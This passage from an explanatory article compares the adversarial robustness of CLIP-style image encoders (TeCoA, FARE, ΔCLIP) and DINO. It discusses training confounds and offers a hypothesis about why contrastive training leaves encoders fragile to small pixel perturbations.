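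Training went through about 5.1 billion samples at 112 × 112 pixels, then 512 million at 224 × 224 and 128 million at 336 × 336. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. The table compares ΔCLIP with two ViT-L/14 encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned at 4/255. Robust accuracy is measured on 1,000 images per dataset under two 100-step attacks.

| Dataset | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, clean | FARE, 4/255 | ΔCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, 4/255 |
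|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 42.5% | 70.8% | 35.4% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.4% | 29.7% | 76.3% | 27.2% | 95.1% | 68.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 37.8% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 12.7% | 91.7% | 88.0% |
| EuroSAT | 22.5% | 6.5% | 18.2% | 11.1% | 37.8% | 5.0% |

ΔCLIP is by far the most robust on three of the four datasets, and on Stanford Cars it lost less than four points under attack. It still uses a contrastive loss and cosine similarity, and its final images have more than twice as many pixels as CLIP's usual ones. The loss, the similarity measure and the larger number of pixels therefore don't make severe fragility unavoidable.

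But we can't attribute the whole improvement to adversarial training. ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder (ViT-H/14) and a larger training set (DataComp-1B) than CLIP. An image-captioning model wrote half of the captions ΔCLIP was trained on. The researchers also added a captioning loss, because early experiments suggested that it improved both clean and robust accuracy.

Encoder size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 fine-tuned with FARE was 48.4% accurate on ImageNet at 2/255, while ΔCLIP reached 60.0% at 4/255. A proper control would be to train the same encoder on the same data and captions without perturbing the images. This would also show how much the perturbations lowered clean accuracy, a drop that the extra data and captions may have masked.

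### Why a remedy may not reveal the cause

Adversarial training can counteract fragility whatever its source. For example, it eventually removed the effect of image size on fragility in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks. FARE's success therefore doesn't rule out the number of pixels as a cause. The two explanations may also be parts of the same process, in which many pixels give an attacker many directions to use and the loss leaves the encoder sensitive to them.

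The remedy is also incomplete. FARE's ViT-L/14, trained on perturbations of up to 2/255, was 46.1% accurate on ImageNet under attacks of that size but only 16.6% accurate at 4/255. Other causes may remain, or the fine-tuning may have been too short or covered too few images. ΔCLIP's higher robustness makes the second explanation more likely.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that it applies equally well to other models. The cross-entropy loss of supervised classifiers also depends only on the network's outputs at the training images, so it wouldn't penalise the instability of the artificial encoder g either.

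Croce and colleagues tested this with DINO, which learns from images alone and has no text encoder, prompts or modality gap. In the test of similarity between pictures, DINO agreed with people 90.2% of the time on clean images but only 1.1% of the time when an attacker could change the third picture by 4/255. After training with FARE's penalty, the figures were 90.9% and 72.2%. The same penalty raised an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32's agreement under attack by about as much, from 0.0% to 71.8%.

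DINO's training already rewards the network for giving similar outputs to altered copies of an image, but that evidently doesn't protect it from an attacker. The missing ingredient must be a more specific penalty on how far the worst small pixel change can move the output. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) reports that label-free adversarial fine-tuning also works for tokenizers, networks that turn an image into a short sequence of symbols.

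The missing penalty can explain why CLIP is more fragile than an ordinary supervised classifier only if supervised training limits sensitivity indirectly and CLIP's training does not. This might be the case because a classifier can ignore any detail that doesn't separate its fixed classes, while CLIP has to keep details that distinguish one caption from another. CLIP's encoder may then respond to more faint patterns. This is only a guess, but if it is right, CLIP's embeddings should move farther than a matched classifier's under the same label-free attack.
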